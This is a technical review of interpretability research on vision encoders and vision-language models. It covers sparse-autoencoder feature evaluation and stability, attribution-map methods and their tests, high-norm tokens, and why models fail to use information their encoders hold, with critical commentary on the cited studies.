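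The researchers defend using shared images to compare features with similar functions across encoders. This is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion to features used for ImageNet classification. Their stated limitations include the small number of models and the possible influence of training data, but not the possibility that ImageNet favours the supervised models. Repeating the experiment with dictionaries and test features from a different kind of dataset would show how much this matters.

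### Scoring features with a language model

Human experiments are slow, so Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, replaced the participants with a language model. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 squares, and have a vision-language model caption every square.
2. Give a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the feature's activation in each square, and ask what the feature responds to.
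3. Give the language model captions from ten new images, five of which strongly activate the feature, and ask it to predict the activation in each square from its own explanation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions describe. A low score is harder to interpret, because a caption may leave out the texture or shape that activates the feature.

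Chiaburu and colleagues also had 16 people do the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging but weak evidence, especially since both features are easy to name. The language model also scored higher than people on both features, so some features may be predictable to it but not to people.

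Across 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset, the automated score had no strong correlation (beyond ±0.6) with any of the standard SAE measures tested, such as reconstruction quality, sparsity and the overlap between dictionary entries. Moderate relationships are still possible.

The comparison with the monosemanticity score is the most surprising, because that score is also supposed to measure interpretability. The table averages results for each kind of SAE over nine combinations of encoder and dataset. The matching-pursuit SAE picks its entries one at a time and subtracts each entry's contribution before choosing the next.

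| SAE | Share of entries active | Automated score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

Matching pursuit has the best automated score and the worst monosemanticity score. The formula for the latter suggests why. For feature $k$ and $n$ images, it is

$$\mathrm{MS}_k=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq l}a_i\,a_l\,S_{il}$$

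where $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity of two images. The sum is divided by the number of image pairs and not by the total weight of the activations. A feature that is fully active on one image in a hundred, all of them practically identical, therefore scores about 0.0001. A feature that is fully active on every image scores 0.1 if the average similarity is 0.1. In this form, the measure rewards features for being active often, so its disagreement with the automated score is less puzzling than it looks.

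Two of the three kinds of SAE were also hardly sparse. The TopK version used about 2,460 of its 12,288 features to describe a vector of 384 or 768 numbers, which makes good reconstruction easy. The low automated scores of these SAEs are therefore weak evidence about sparser dictionaries like the one for DINOv2, which has about eight active features per token.

### Matching features to labelled concepts

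If people have already labelled a concept in thousands of images, researchers can check whether any feature is active on the same images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this with 312 attributes of birds, such as the colour of the belly, and with the object categories in COCO. They measured the overlap by

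$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the images where the concept is present and the feature is active, $FP$ those where only the feature is active, and $FN$ those where only the concept is present. Since an SAE may split one concept among several features, they also allowed groups of up to three features, which count as active when any member is. They built each group one feature at a time, choosing each new feature based on the images the earlier ones missed. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single features.

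A feature can match a label only because two things tend to occur together. The best match for "sports ball" in one dictionary responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one thing at a time, for example turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street. They compiled 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes. If the matched features really encode the attribute, those for "spotted" should become active and those for "plain" should fall silent:

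$$\text{score}=\Delta_{\text{added}}-\Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether the matched group is active. A perfect result would be $1-(-1)=2$ for birds and 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove objects.

Both tests clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. The monosemanticity score barely did, and a measure of whether images keep the same neighbours was higher for untrained SAEs than for trained ones. This is good evidence that some popular measures can't be trusted on their own.

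Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For a TopK SAE on CLIP vectors of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 entries, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The decline was milder for DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but they trained their SAEs on the fairly small bird and COCO datasets. For two kinds of SAE trained on birds, reconstruction error on new images rose with dictionary size, which suggests overfitting. Some of the best dictionaries for birds had fewer entries than the CLIP vectors have dimensions. The ideal size could be much larger for an SAE trained on millions of images.

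No SAE matched the labels as well as linear probes trained on the same vectors. The vectors therefore held more linearly readable information about these attributes than the SAEs isolated in a few features. But the labels are an imperfect test of whether a feature is understandable. One group matched to "orange upperparts" responded to birds with orange underparts, so it had a clear meaning, but the labels divide bird coloring differently. A feature for motion blur could also be easy to understand and match none of the labels.

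### Whether a second training run finds the same features

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this by pairing the entries of two dictionaries as favourably as possible:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}\big|$$

All entries have length 1, and $\pi$ matches each entry of the first dictionary to a different entry in the second. Identical dictionaries score 1. TopK SAEs on DINOv2 that differed only in their random seed scored about 0.5. Changing 5 or 10 per cent of the training data had a similar effect. Older dictionary-learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the vectors less well.

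Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts survive a new run. An average similarity of 0.5 doesn't establish this, because it would also result if every concept had a match with a similarity of 0.5. In the first case, researchers could train twice and keep the concepts that recur, but in the second, none would recur exactly.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports a more optimistic figure for DINOv2, with 83.7 per cent of features recurring in a second run. The share was 80.4 per cent for the supervised ViT-B, but only about 50 per cent for CLIP and DINOv3. The standard is lenient, because a feature counts as recurring if its similarity to any feature in the other dictionary exceeds 0.5, and several features may share a match. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues describe an important rabbit feature as having no counterpart, although its closest match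 has a similarity of 0.58. That feature would count as stable under the 0.5 threshold.

A feature's stability, or how reliably it recurs, also seems largely unrelated to how easily people can understand it. DINOv2 had the most stable features and the lowest localizability. Restricting the analysis to stable features changed no encoder's localizability by more than 3.3 points.

As a remedy, Fel and colleagues propose the archetypal SAE, which restricts its entries to weighted averages of the encoder's vectors, much like the DINOv2 dictionary with 32,000 entries:

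$$D=WA,\qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j W_{ij}=1$$

The rows of $A$ are the encoder's vectors and the rows of $D$ are the dictionary entries. Suppose all the vectors lie on the line between $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the SAE may use two entries at a time. An ordinary SAE could rebuild them perfectly with the entries $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with the two ends of the line, or with many pairs in between, so the pair it learns may depend on the random start. An archetypal SAE's entries must lie on the line, and only the two ends can rebuild every vector without negative weights.

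Fel and colleagues report that restricting dictionary entries to averages makes dictionaries about as stable as those from older methods. A relaxed version, which lets entries lie slightly outside the range of these averages, also reconstructs as well as the best ordinary SAEs.

However, a constraint can make every run produce the same wrong answer. If the concepts in the example were $(1,0)$ for bark and $(0,1)$ for leaves, and every image contained a mixture of the two, the archetypal SAE would find two mixtures each time. An ordinary SAE might find the separate concepts in some runs. The relaxed version would help only if the true directions lay close to the data.

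## Which parts of an image a representation depends on

A feature can be active in one part of an image but depend on another, as with the "Elsewhere" features of DINOv2. Attribution maps are meant to find the part it depends on by scoring how much each region contributed to a chosen number, such as the feature's activation.

### Choosing a number to explain

An encoder outputs a vector with hundreds of entries, which has to be reduced to one number before we can map the parts of the image it depends on. One common choice is the score of a class, $w_c\cdot h(x)$, from a linear head trained on the frozen representation $h(x)$. Another is the similarity between the image and a text, which works only for encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP. A third is the activation of one SAE feature.

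Each choice brings in something from outside the encoder. A class score depends on the head's training, a similarity depends on the wording of the text and on the text encoder, and an SAE feature belongs to a dictionary that a second training run may not reproduce. No single map shows what the whole vector depends on. A map for "dog", for example, can leave out a region that strongly affects the representation in ways unrelated to dogs.

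### Gradients, attention and random masks

Gradient times input is the simplest method. For a target number $s$ and an input with entries $x_i$, it gives each entry the score

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

If $s$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, these scores are exactly the terms of the sum. For other functions they can be badly wrong. Suppose $s=\min(x,1)$ and $x=2$. A small change in $x$ doesn't affect $s$, so the gradient and the score are both 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower $s$ from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative reference, such as a black image, to the real input. Here the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying it by the input of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

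Attention rollout follows the attention weights through the network. It averages the attention matrices of a layer's heads, adds the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the results:

$$R=\tilde A_L\cdots\tilde A_2\tilde A_1,\qquad \tilde A_\ell=\tfrac12(A_\ell+I)$$

The map is the row of $R$ for the CLS token. If 0.6 of the CLS token's mixture in one layer comes from a sky token, and 0.5 of the sky token's mixture in the layer before came from a bird token, this route adds $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to the bird token's credit. Rollout uses neither the tokens' contents nor the target number, so an image with a dog and a car gets the same map for "dog" as for "car".

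RISE treats the network as a black box:

1. Generate thousands of random masks, each of which hides part of the image.
2. Run the encoder on every masked image and record the target number.
3. For each pixel, average the numbers from the images in which that pixel was visible.

Written as a formula, with $M_n(i)=1$ if mask $n$ leaves pixel $i$ visible, $p$ the probability of that, and $N$ masks in total, the map is

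$$H_i=\frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N}s(x\odot M_n)\,M_n(i)$$

RISE works for any of the three targets but is slow. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.2 seconds per image for RISE and 0.017 seconds for its gradient method.

### Methods built for CLIP-style encoders

Grad-ECLIP explains the similarity $S$ between an image and a text. CLIP computes its image vector from the CLS token alone, and in the last layer that token receives an attention output $o=\sum_i a_iv_i$, where $a_i$ is the attention to token $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector copied from it. Grad-ECLIP takes the gradient of the similarity with respect to $o$ and scores every patch by

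$$H_i=\max\!\big(0,\;\lambda_i\,w\cdot v_i\big),\qquad w=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o}$$

With $\lambda_i=a_i$, this would be gradient times input for the attention output, divided among the patches. But the attention weights in CLIP are so concentrated on a few tokens that the map would look much like raw attention. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a looser weight, the match between the CLS token's query and each token's key, rescaled to between 0 and 1. They also run the last attention layer with one head instead of CLIP's twelve. With twelve heads, the map highlighted some of the surroundings as well as the named object. The single-head map may therefore omit context that CLIP uses.

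LeGrad, from Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, asks how the target would change if tokens paid more attention to a given patch. At each layer $\ell$, it averages all the tokens, compares the average with the text to get a score $s^\ell$, and takes the gradient with respect to the attention matrix $A^\ell$:

$$E_j=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{m(n+1)}\sum_{h,i}\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\partial s^\ell}{\partial A^\ell_{h,i,j}}\right)$$

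Here $j$ is the patch receiving attention, $i$ runs over the $n+1$ tokens attending to it, and $h$ runs over the $m$ heads. For SigLIP, the method uses the pooling module's attention instead. CLIP itself never computes the scores $s^\ell$, because its output comes from the CLS token after the last layer. Tests are therefore needed to show whether the resulting map describes CLIP's own similarity score.

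### Testing the maps

A basic test of a saliency map is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced such checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A map that changes with the weights passes the test but can still be wrong.

Deletion tests, which are more demanding, remove the highest-scoring pixels first and measure how quickly the model's performance falls. Insertion tests start from an empty image and add the highest-scoring pixels first. Zhao and colleagues ran both tests in 100 steps, up to half of the pixels, and averaged CLIP's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy over the steps. The last column of the table shows the result of a localization test, measured as the share of images in which the map's highest point lies on the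 labelled object. Grad-CAM weights the channels of a layer by their average gradients, and CLIPSurgery compares the text directly with patch features from a modified CLIP.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highest point on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 12% |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 14% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18% |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 58% |
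| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89% |

Grad-ECLIP performs well, even though it replaces CLIP's attention weights with looser ones, $\lambda_i$. Setting all the $\lambda_i$ to 1 made deletion and insertion slightly worse, at 0.254 and 0.372. CLIPSurgery matches Grad-ECLIP on insertion but does worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIPSurgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletions often miss the pixels that matter most.

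They also warn that localization doesn't measure faithfulness to the model. If CLIP recognises a boat partly from the water, a faithful map should highlight the water, but it will score lower on localization for doing so. The two measures can differ widely, as they did when Bousselham and colleagues compared LeGrad with the patch maps from Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of CLIP, using a ViT-B. When they removed the most important regions first, average accuracy was 14.0 per cent with LeGrad's maps and 14.3 per cent with the decomposition's. On a localization test with thousands of object classes, LeGrad scored 48.4 and the decomposition 9.4. That test turned each map into a region by thresholding it at half of its range, so a map with a few very high values would score badly even if it ranked the patches correctly.

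Deletion tests can mislead because a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything the encoder saw in training. Accuracy may fall because the image is unusual, regardless of what the missing pixels contained.

Another test is whether maps help people predict the model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues showed 34 people an image with two captions and asked which one CLIP would score higher. Accuracy was 67.6 per cent without Grad-ECLIP maps and 80.0 per cent with them. I would not put much weight on this result, because everyone did the trials without maps before the trials with them and may have improved with practice. The reported p-value of 0.032 is also one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

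Zhao and colleagues found that the map for a phrase such as "young horse" was almost identical to the sum of the maps for its words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.975 for adjectives and nouns that fit the image. Before negative values are dropped, the maps must add up whenever the text vectors do, however the image encoder works, because only $w$ in the formula for $H_i$ depends on the text, and $w$ is proportional to the text vector. So even if the maps are faithful, their similarity does not show that CLIP looks for the two concepts separately and adds them up.

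### The same backbone with a different head

For encoders without a paired text encoder, an attribution map usually explains a class score, so it also depends on the classification head that produces the score. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze a range of backbones and changed only the loss used to train a linear classifier on top.

The standard loss, cross-entropy, applies a softmax to the class scores. Adding the same vector $\Delta w$ to the weights of every class raises all the scores of an image by the same amount, and the softmax cancels it:

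$$\frac{e^{(w_c+\Delta w)\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+\Delta w)\cdot a}}=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot a}}$$

Infinitely many heads thus give identical predictions, and training does not favor any of them, but their maps can look completely different. Suppose the representation is the sum of two patches, a dog patch $(1,0)$ and a grass patch $(0,1)$, and the head has the weights $(1,0)$ for "dog" and $(0,0)$ for "car". The dog patch contributes 1 to the score for "dog" and the grass patch contributes 0. Adding $(0,3)$ to the weights of both classes leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the grass patch now contributes 3 to the score for "dog".

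Gairola and colleagues built such a pair of equivalent heads for a real network. They tested the maps on grids of images from different classes, measuring the share of positive attribution that fell on the image of the right class. That share was 65.7 per cent for one head and 11.9 per cent for the other.

Binary cross-entropy is computed separately for each class, as a yes-or-no decision, so raising all the scores together now changes the loss. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer. With this method and convolutional ResNet-50 backbones, switching to binary cross-entropy raised the localization score from 52 to 92 per cent for DINO and from 19 to 51 per cent for CLIP. For a DINO ViT-B, the gains were 5 to 12 points, depending on the method, while classification accuracy barely changed (77.2 and 77.6 per cent).

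The 4.8-point localization gain for rollout is puzzling, because rollout uses only the attention weights of the frozen backbone and should give the same map under any head. Either the version of rollout or the set of test images must have depended on the head.

Changing the target is an easier fix than retraining. Adding the same vector to every class doesn't change the difference between the score for "dog" and the average score over all classes, so equivalent heads would give the same map for that difference, at least with methods that are linear in the head's weights. In the example above, the grass would contribute nothing under either head. Researchers can learn little about two encoders by comparing their maps unless they fix this problem first.

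### Pairs of patches

A similarity depends on two inputs, and a heatmap covers only one of them. Suppose image A has two patches that contribute $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to its vector, and image B has two that contribute $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The image vectors are $(2,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and their dot product is 1. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for each pair of patches:

| | B, patch 1 | B, patch 2 | Total |
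|---|---|---|---|
| A, patch 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A, patch 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The similarity of 1 consists of a match worth 2 and a clash worth −1. A heatmap over A contains only the row totals, so it can't show which part of B each patch matches or clashes with. A method that discards negative values would also hide the clash. If A had a single patch contributing $(2,1)$, its heatmap would show only the total of 1, which hides both the match and the clash.

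Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, compute such tables for real encoders. They use integrated gradients to split the image vector into one contribution $u_i$ per patch and the text vector into one contribution $t_j$ per word piece. The attribution for a pair is $A_{ij}=u_i\cdot t_j$. If $f$ is the similarity, $a$ and $b$ the two inputs, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ their references (a black image and a row of padding), then

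$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

apart from a small numerical error. The table adds up to the similarity itself only if the three terms with a reference are close to zero. This is plausible for an image and a text. For two images it probably fails in CLIP, because any two CLIP image vectors tend to be fairly similar, and a black image is unlikely to be an exception.

For comparison, Moeller and colleagues also deleted patches in random order in their deletion test. With OpenAI's CLIP, the area under the falling similarity curve was 16.3 for their method and 20.5 for random deletion. The other four methods they tested scored between 20.3 and 24.0, so none was clearly better than random deletion.

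Unlike a single map, the pairs show that in CLIP, one object in an image often counts as evidence against the word for another, such as a dog against the word "frisbee". For COCO photographs whose captions mention two different objects, the attribution between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1 per cent of cases, and the attribution between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6 per cent.

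Moeller and colleagues also measured how much of the positive attribution fell inside an object's bounding box. In a CLIP model trained on LAION, the average ranged from 92 per cent for sheep to 7 per cent for snowboards. They interpret such gaps as differences in how well the model connects words with objects. Object size may explain part of the gap, since attribution spread evenly over the image would score 50 per cent for an object that fills half of it and 2 per cent for a thin board that fills 2 per cent. But fine-tuning on COCO improved the scores of most classes without changing any boxes, so size can't explain all of it. About half of the worst cases were scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where certain objects nearly always appear together.

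### Why a patch token is not a report on its patch

Grad-ECLIP and the method from Moeller and colleagues score tokens deep inside the network, then draw each score at the token's original patch. By that depth, however, the token also holds information from elsewhere in the image.

*Vision transformers need registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens whose vectors are far longer than the rest. According to the summary in *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026), these tokens appear mostly in uniform areas such as the background and receive strong attention from the CLS token. Probes trained on them recover the patch's position and pixels poorly, but a single high-norm token is better than an ordinary patch token for classifying the whole image. The encoder seems to reuse uninformative patches to store information about the scene. This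 explains why raw attention maps often highlight a few spots of empty sky or wall, as Bousselham and colleagues observed.

Darcet and colleagues trained the encoder with register tokens, which store this information instead, and the long patch tokens disappeared. This requires retraining the encoder, which few users can afford. In *Vision transformers don't need trained registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that a small set of neurons produces the long tokens. They add one untrained token to a finished encoder and move the activations of those neurons onto it, which has much the same effect as training with registers.

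DINOv3's training also deals with a different problem. The loss term that keeps the similarities between its patch tokens from degrading in long runs is called Gram anchoring:

$$L_{\mathrm{Gram}}=\big\|X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\big\|_F^2$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the student's patch tokens, scaled to length 1, and those of $X_G$ come from a version of the teacher from before the similarities degraded. Each matrix product contains the similarity of every pair of patches. The loss keeps these similarities close to their earlier values, but the tokens can still change together, since applying the same rotation to all of them doesn't affect the loss. It therefore helps the tokens of two patches of the same cat stay similar, without requiring either token to describe only its own patch.

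### Local and global features

Ro and colleagues looked for the SAE features behind the long tokens. They cut two overlapping crops from each image, one shifted diagonally by exactly one patch, so the shared patches had identical pixels but different positions and surroundings. The long tokens often appeared in different places, with identical pixels producing a long token in one crop and an ordinary one in the other. Between the two crops, the CLS token's attention to the long tokens moved by an average of 7.0 patch widths in DINOv2, compared with 0.6 for its attention to ordinary tokens. In SigLIP 2 the figures were 7.2 and 3.7. Some of this gap is expected, because attention to a handful of tokens can shift much further than attention spread over hundreds.

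They then gave every SAE feature a score for how far its activation moved between the crops. Features with low scores are "local" in their terms, and features with high scores "global". In CLIP-B/16, the global features were about 50 times more active on long tokens than on ordinary ones. To find out what each group contributes, the researchers subtracted it from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes:

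| Encoder and test | Original | Without global features | Without local features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16, ImageNet | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, ImageNet | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| CLIP-B/16, segmentation | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| DINOv2-B, segmentation | 25.3 | 26.1 | 15.5 |
| SigLIP2-B, segmentation | 35.6 | 35.4 | 16.9 |

The segmentation results are consistent across encoders and support the idea that the local group carries most of the detail about individual patches. However, that group is much larger, with 17,329 of the 24,576 features in CLIP-B/16, so removing it takes away more information of every kind. Removing random groups of the same size would show how much of the damage is specific to losing local features. For the larger CLIP at high resolution, classification improved whichever group the researchers removed, which is hard to explain if each group simply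 serves a different task.

The labels are also misleading for some features. The score measures whether a feature moves. A feature that was equally active on every patch, such as one for dim lighting, wouldn't move, so it would count as local even though it describes the whole image. "Stable" and "unstable" would be safer names.

### Influential tokens outside the object

If encoders store information about an object in other parts of the image, then changing those tokens should affect the output. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested this with activation patching, restoring one token at one layer of CLIP's run on a noisy image to its value from the clean image. The token's influence is the share of the lost image-text similarity that this recovers:

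$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\mathrm{patched}}-s_{\mathrm{noisy}}}{s_{\mathrm{clean}}-s_{\mathrm{noisy}}}$$

Kumar S and colleagues compared $\Gamma$ with the intersection over union of the token's patch and the box around the object named in the text. Over 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062. In six larger vision-language models it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, although some single tokens had a strong influence. They conclude that a token can matter without lying on the object, and call the evidence from the larger models preliminary.

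The overlap measure may make the correlation look weaker than it is. A patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches has an intersection over union of 1/20, or 0.05. One of their main examples, a token with an influence of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, could therefore be in the middle of the object. Measuring the share of the patch inside the box would avoid this problem. Their better evidence is that several of the most influential tokens did not overlap the box.

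A background token can be influential for at least two reasons. The pixels there may matter, as water does for recognising a boat, or attention may have brought information into the token from the object. Comparing the effect of restoring the token at different layers helps to distinguish these. Before the first layer, tokens have not exchanged information, so restoring one restores only its own patch, and a strong effect would mean that the background pixels matter. If a background token becomes influential only in later layers, it has more likely picked up its information from other tokens. A simple next step would be to check whether these tokens are also the ones with unusually large norms.

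## When a vision-language model fails to use what its encoder holds

Suppose a vision-language model reports three cups on a table that holds four, while a probe on its encoder's output gives the right number. It is tempting to blame the language model, and many researchers do. Their argument goes like this:

1. A readout recovers the correct answer from the encoder's output.
2. The vision-language model answers wrongly about the same image.
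3. So the fault lies after the encoder.

If the premises are true, the encoder did not lose the information. But the conclusion also assumes that the language model could have done what the readout did. The readout may have learned the task from labelled examples that the language model was not trained on, its designers may have specified which locations it reads, or it may rely on a cue that the language model can't extract. The projector, which connects the two networks, may also discard the information.

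### Direct readouts and whole models

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) made an early version of this argument, using visual tests that a five-year-old could pass. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison, using existing systems in which another team had connected four frozen encoders to the language model Vicuna and trained only the projector. The encoders' vectors were therefore the same in both halves of the comparison.

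Three of their six tasks show a marked point in one image and four candidates in another. The model has to find the same physical point, the same part of a different object, or a part with the same function. Here the readout picks the candidate whose patch token is most similar to the marked one. In the other three tasks, the model has to decide which of two objects is closer, which of two pictures matches the style of a third, or which of three or four images shows a different object. Only the depth readout needed training.

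Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the readout, the full model, and the full model with a blank image.

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same physical point | 25% | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1 | 63.2 / 24.6 / 24.0 |
| Same object part | 25% | 53.6 / 22.5 / 29.8 | 39.1 / 30.4 / 31.5 |
| Same function | 25% | 41.1 / 15.5 / 15.4 | 24.8 / 14.7 / 16.0 |
| Closer object | 50% | 88.7 / 65.3 / 59.7 | 84.0 / 66.3 / 61.2 |
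| Art style | 50% | 67.5 / 53.0 / 44.6 | 74.4 / 42.7 / 42.8 |
| Different object | 25–33% | 59.8 / 31.5 / 31.1 | 58.7 / 32.0 / 30.7 |

The readouts beat the full models every time, and the models often did no better with the image than without it. DINOv2 had the best readout on five tasks, but the model built on it wasn't the best on any task.

SigLIP's readout scored 24.8 per cent on matching functions, where random guesses would average 25, although Fu and colleagues describe the encoders as well above chance on all tasks. That result therefore doesn't show that the encoder holds information the full model fails to use. Missing visual information can't fully explain full-model scores near 15 per cent, because they are below chance. A model that always picks the same letter can score that low if the letter is rarely correct. Fu and colleagues found that the models favoured particular letters,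 in much the same proportions with and without an image, so part of the failure lies in how the models answer multiple-choice questions.

Vicuna's weights also stayed frozen, so it had never learned to work with images. Frozen weights can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL showed the same pattern even though their developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the system.

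### What the readout knows in advance

The readouts for matching points have a large advantage over the full model because Fu and colleagues gave them the positions of all five points and the rule for comparing them. The full model has to find the labels, compare the right places and connect the result to a letter, and it could fail at any of these steps.

The probes in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* have a similar advantage. They recovered the coordinates of dots in scatter plots from the encoders of three models with 100 per cent accuracy. Yet when LLaMA-3.2 had to list the coordinates, its accuracy fell from 91 per cent on the simplest plots to 20 per cent on crowded ones. Each kind of dot, such as the red square, had its own probe, and the axes always ran from 0 to 8. A probe could therefore learn to match a position in the image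 to the value 3 without using the numbers on the axis.

LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did substantially better on basic questions, such as the distance between two dots, when the correct coordinates were added to the text. This is better evidence that the models struggled to extract coordinates themselves. But the added coordinates made their answers worse when they had to judge correlations or clusters among many dots, so missing coordinates can't be the only problem with charts.

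Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested whether models respond when the relevant evidence becomes harder to see. Zhang blurred the region that a question asks about and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed:

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,q)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{\mathrm{blurred}},q)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ is the question, and the KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are equal. Zhang selected 83 cases in which this visual sensitivity index was below 0.05 for Qwen3-VL. Linear probes on the encoders of six models distinguished the blurred images from the originals with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, but blurring changed the models' most likely next word in only 2 to 11 per cent of cases.

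These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The probe detects blur, but the question isn't about blur. If a blurred dog is still recognisable, a model that uses the image perfectly will still answer "yes" when asked whether there is a dog. Zhang also chose the cases because one model's output had barely changed. This makes a low rate of change almost certain for that model, and more likely for the others because sensitivity correlates across models.

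The error rates don't support a simple link between insensitivity and failure either. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if objects are present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5 per cent of the least sensitive fifth of questions and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, it was wrong on 15 per cent of the least sensitive fifth and 25 per cent of the most sensitive fifth.

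### Probes that see only what the model sees

A fairer probe reads the vector from which the model produces its answer, without knowing where in the image to look. Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, used such probes on tasks that require matching something across two images. Zhang compared them with a readout at the correct regions and with the model's own answers, before and after a calibration that corrects for favourite letters. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are:

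| Task | Answers | Calibrated answers | Probe at answer position | Readout at correct regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of abstract shapes | 41% | about 43% | 64% | 100% |
| Same physical point | 77.0% | 77.8% | 80.4% | about 86% |
| Same part of another object | 43.8% | 46.0% | 43.3% | about 60% |

The perfect score in the first row is uninformative, because the matching shapes have identical pixels and any reasonable comparison of the right regions would succeed. The gap of about 21 points between the calibrated answers and the answer-position probe matters more, because it means the result of the comparison often reaches the place where the model forms its answer, but the model's output doesn't reflect it.

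When the task is to match parts of different objects, the model fails at an earlier stage. The language model's image tokens contain useful information about the match, but a probe at the answer position does no better than the model itself. A model can therefore fail after the encoder in at least two ways, which need different fixes.

Even the better probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. When Zhang removed or amplified that component at one layer, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, which suggests that the model's answers don't depend on it. However, a much stronger push towards a different letter at the same layer switched only 2.8 to 3.8 per cent of answers on the shapes, so the layer may just have little influence on the output.

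### Losses between the encoder and the answer

Researchers can test whether the projector discards information by applying the same readout before and after it. Fu and colleagues did this and found that the information mostly survived the projector and nearly all the layers of the language model. For DINOv2, the readouts of function and art style then dropped sharply in the language model's last layer. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also compared the models' answers with probes on the encoder, the projector and the language model's output.

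The projector may do more harm in some models than in others. In the chart study, probes for coordinates were perfect on the encoders. Inside the language model, they stayed fairly accurate in InternVL3 but became much less accurate in LLaVA-OneVision and did not recover, so the loss of accessible information happened after the encoder. InternVL3 was also the best of the three models at listing coordinates.

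Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found that training a vision-language model can make its visual features worse. LLaVA-OneVision's developers started with a SigLIP encoder and trained it further with the rest of the system. Liu and colleagues compared the original SigLIP with the further-trained encoder's output after the projector. The original did better on all six tests of segmentation and matching, including semantic segmentation, where it scored 59.1 against 51.1. The drop could come from the extra training, the projector, or both.

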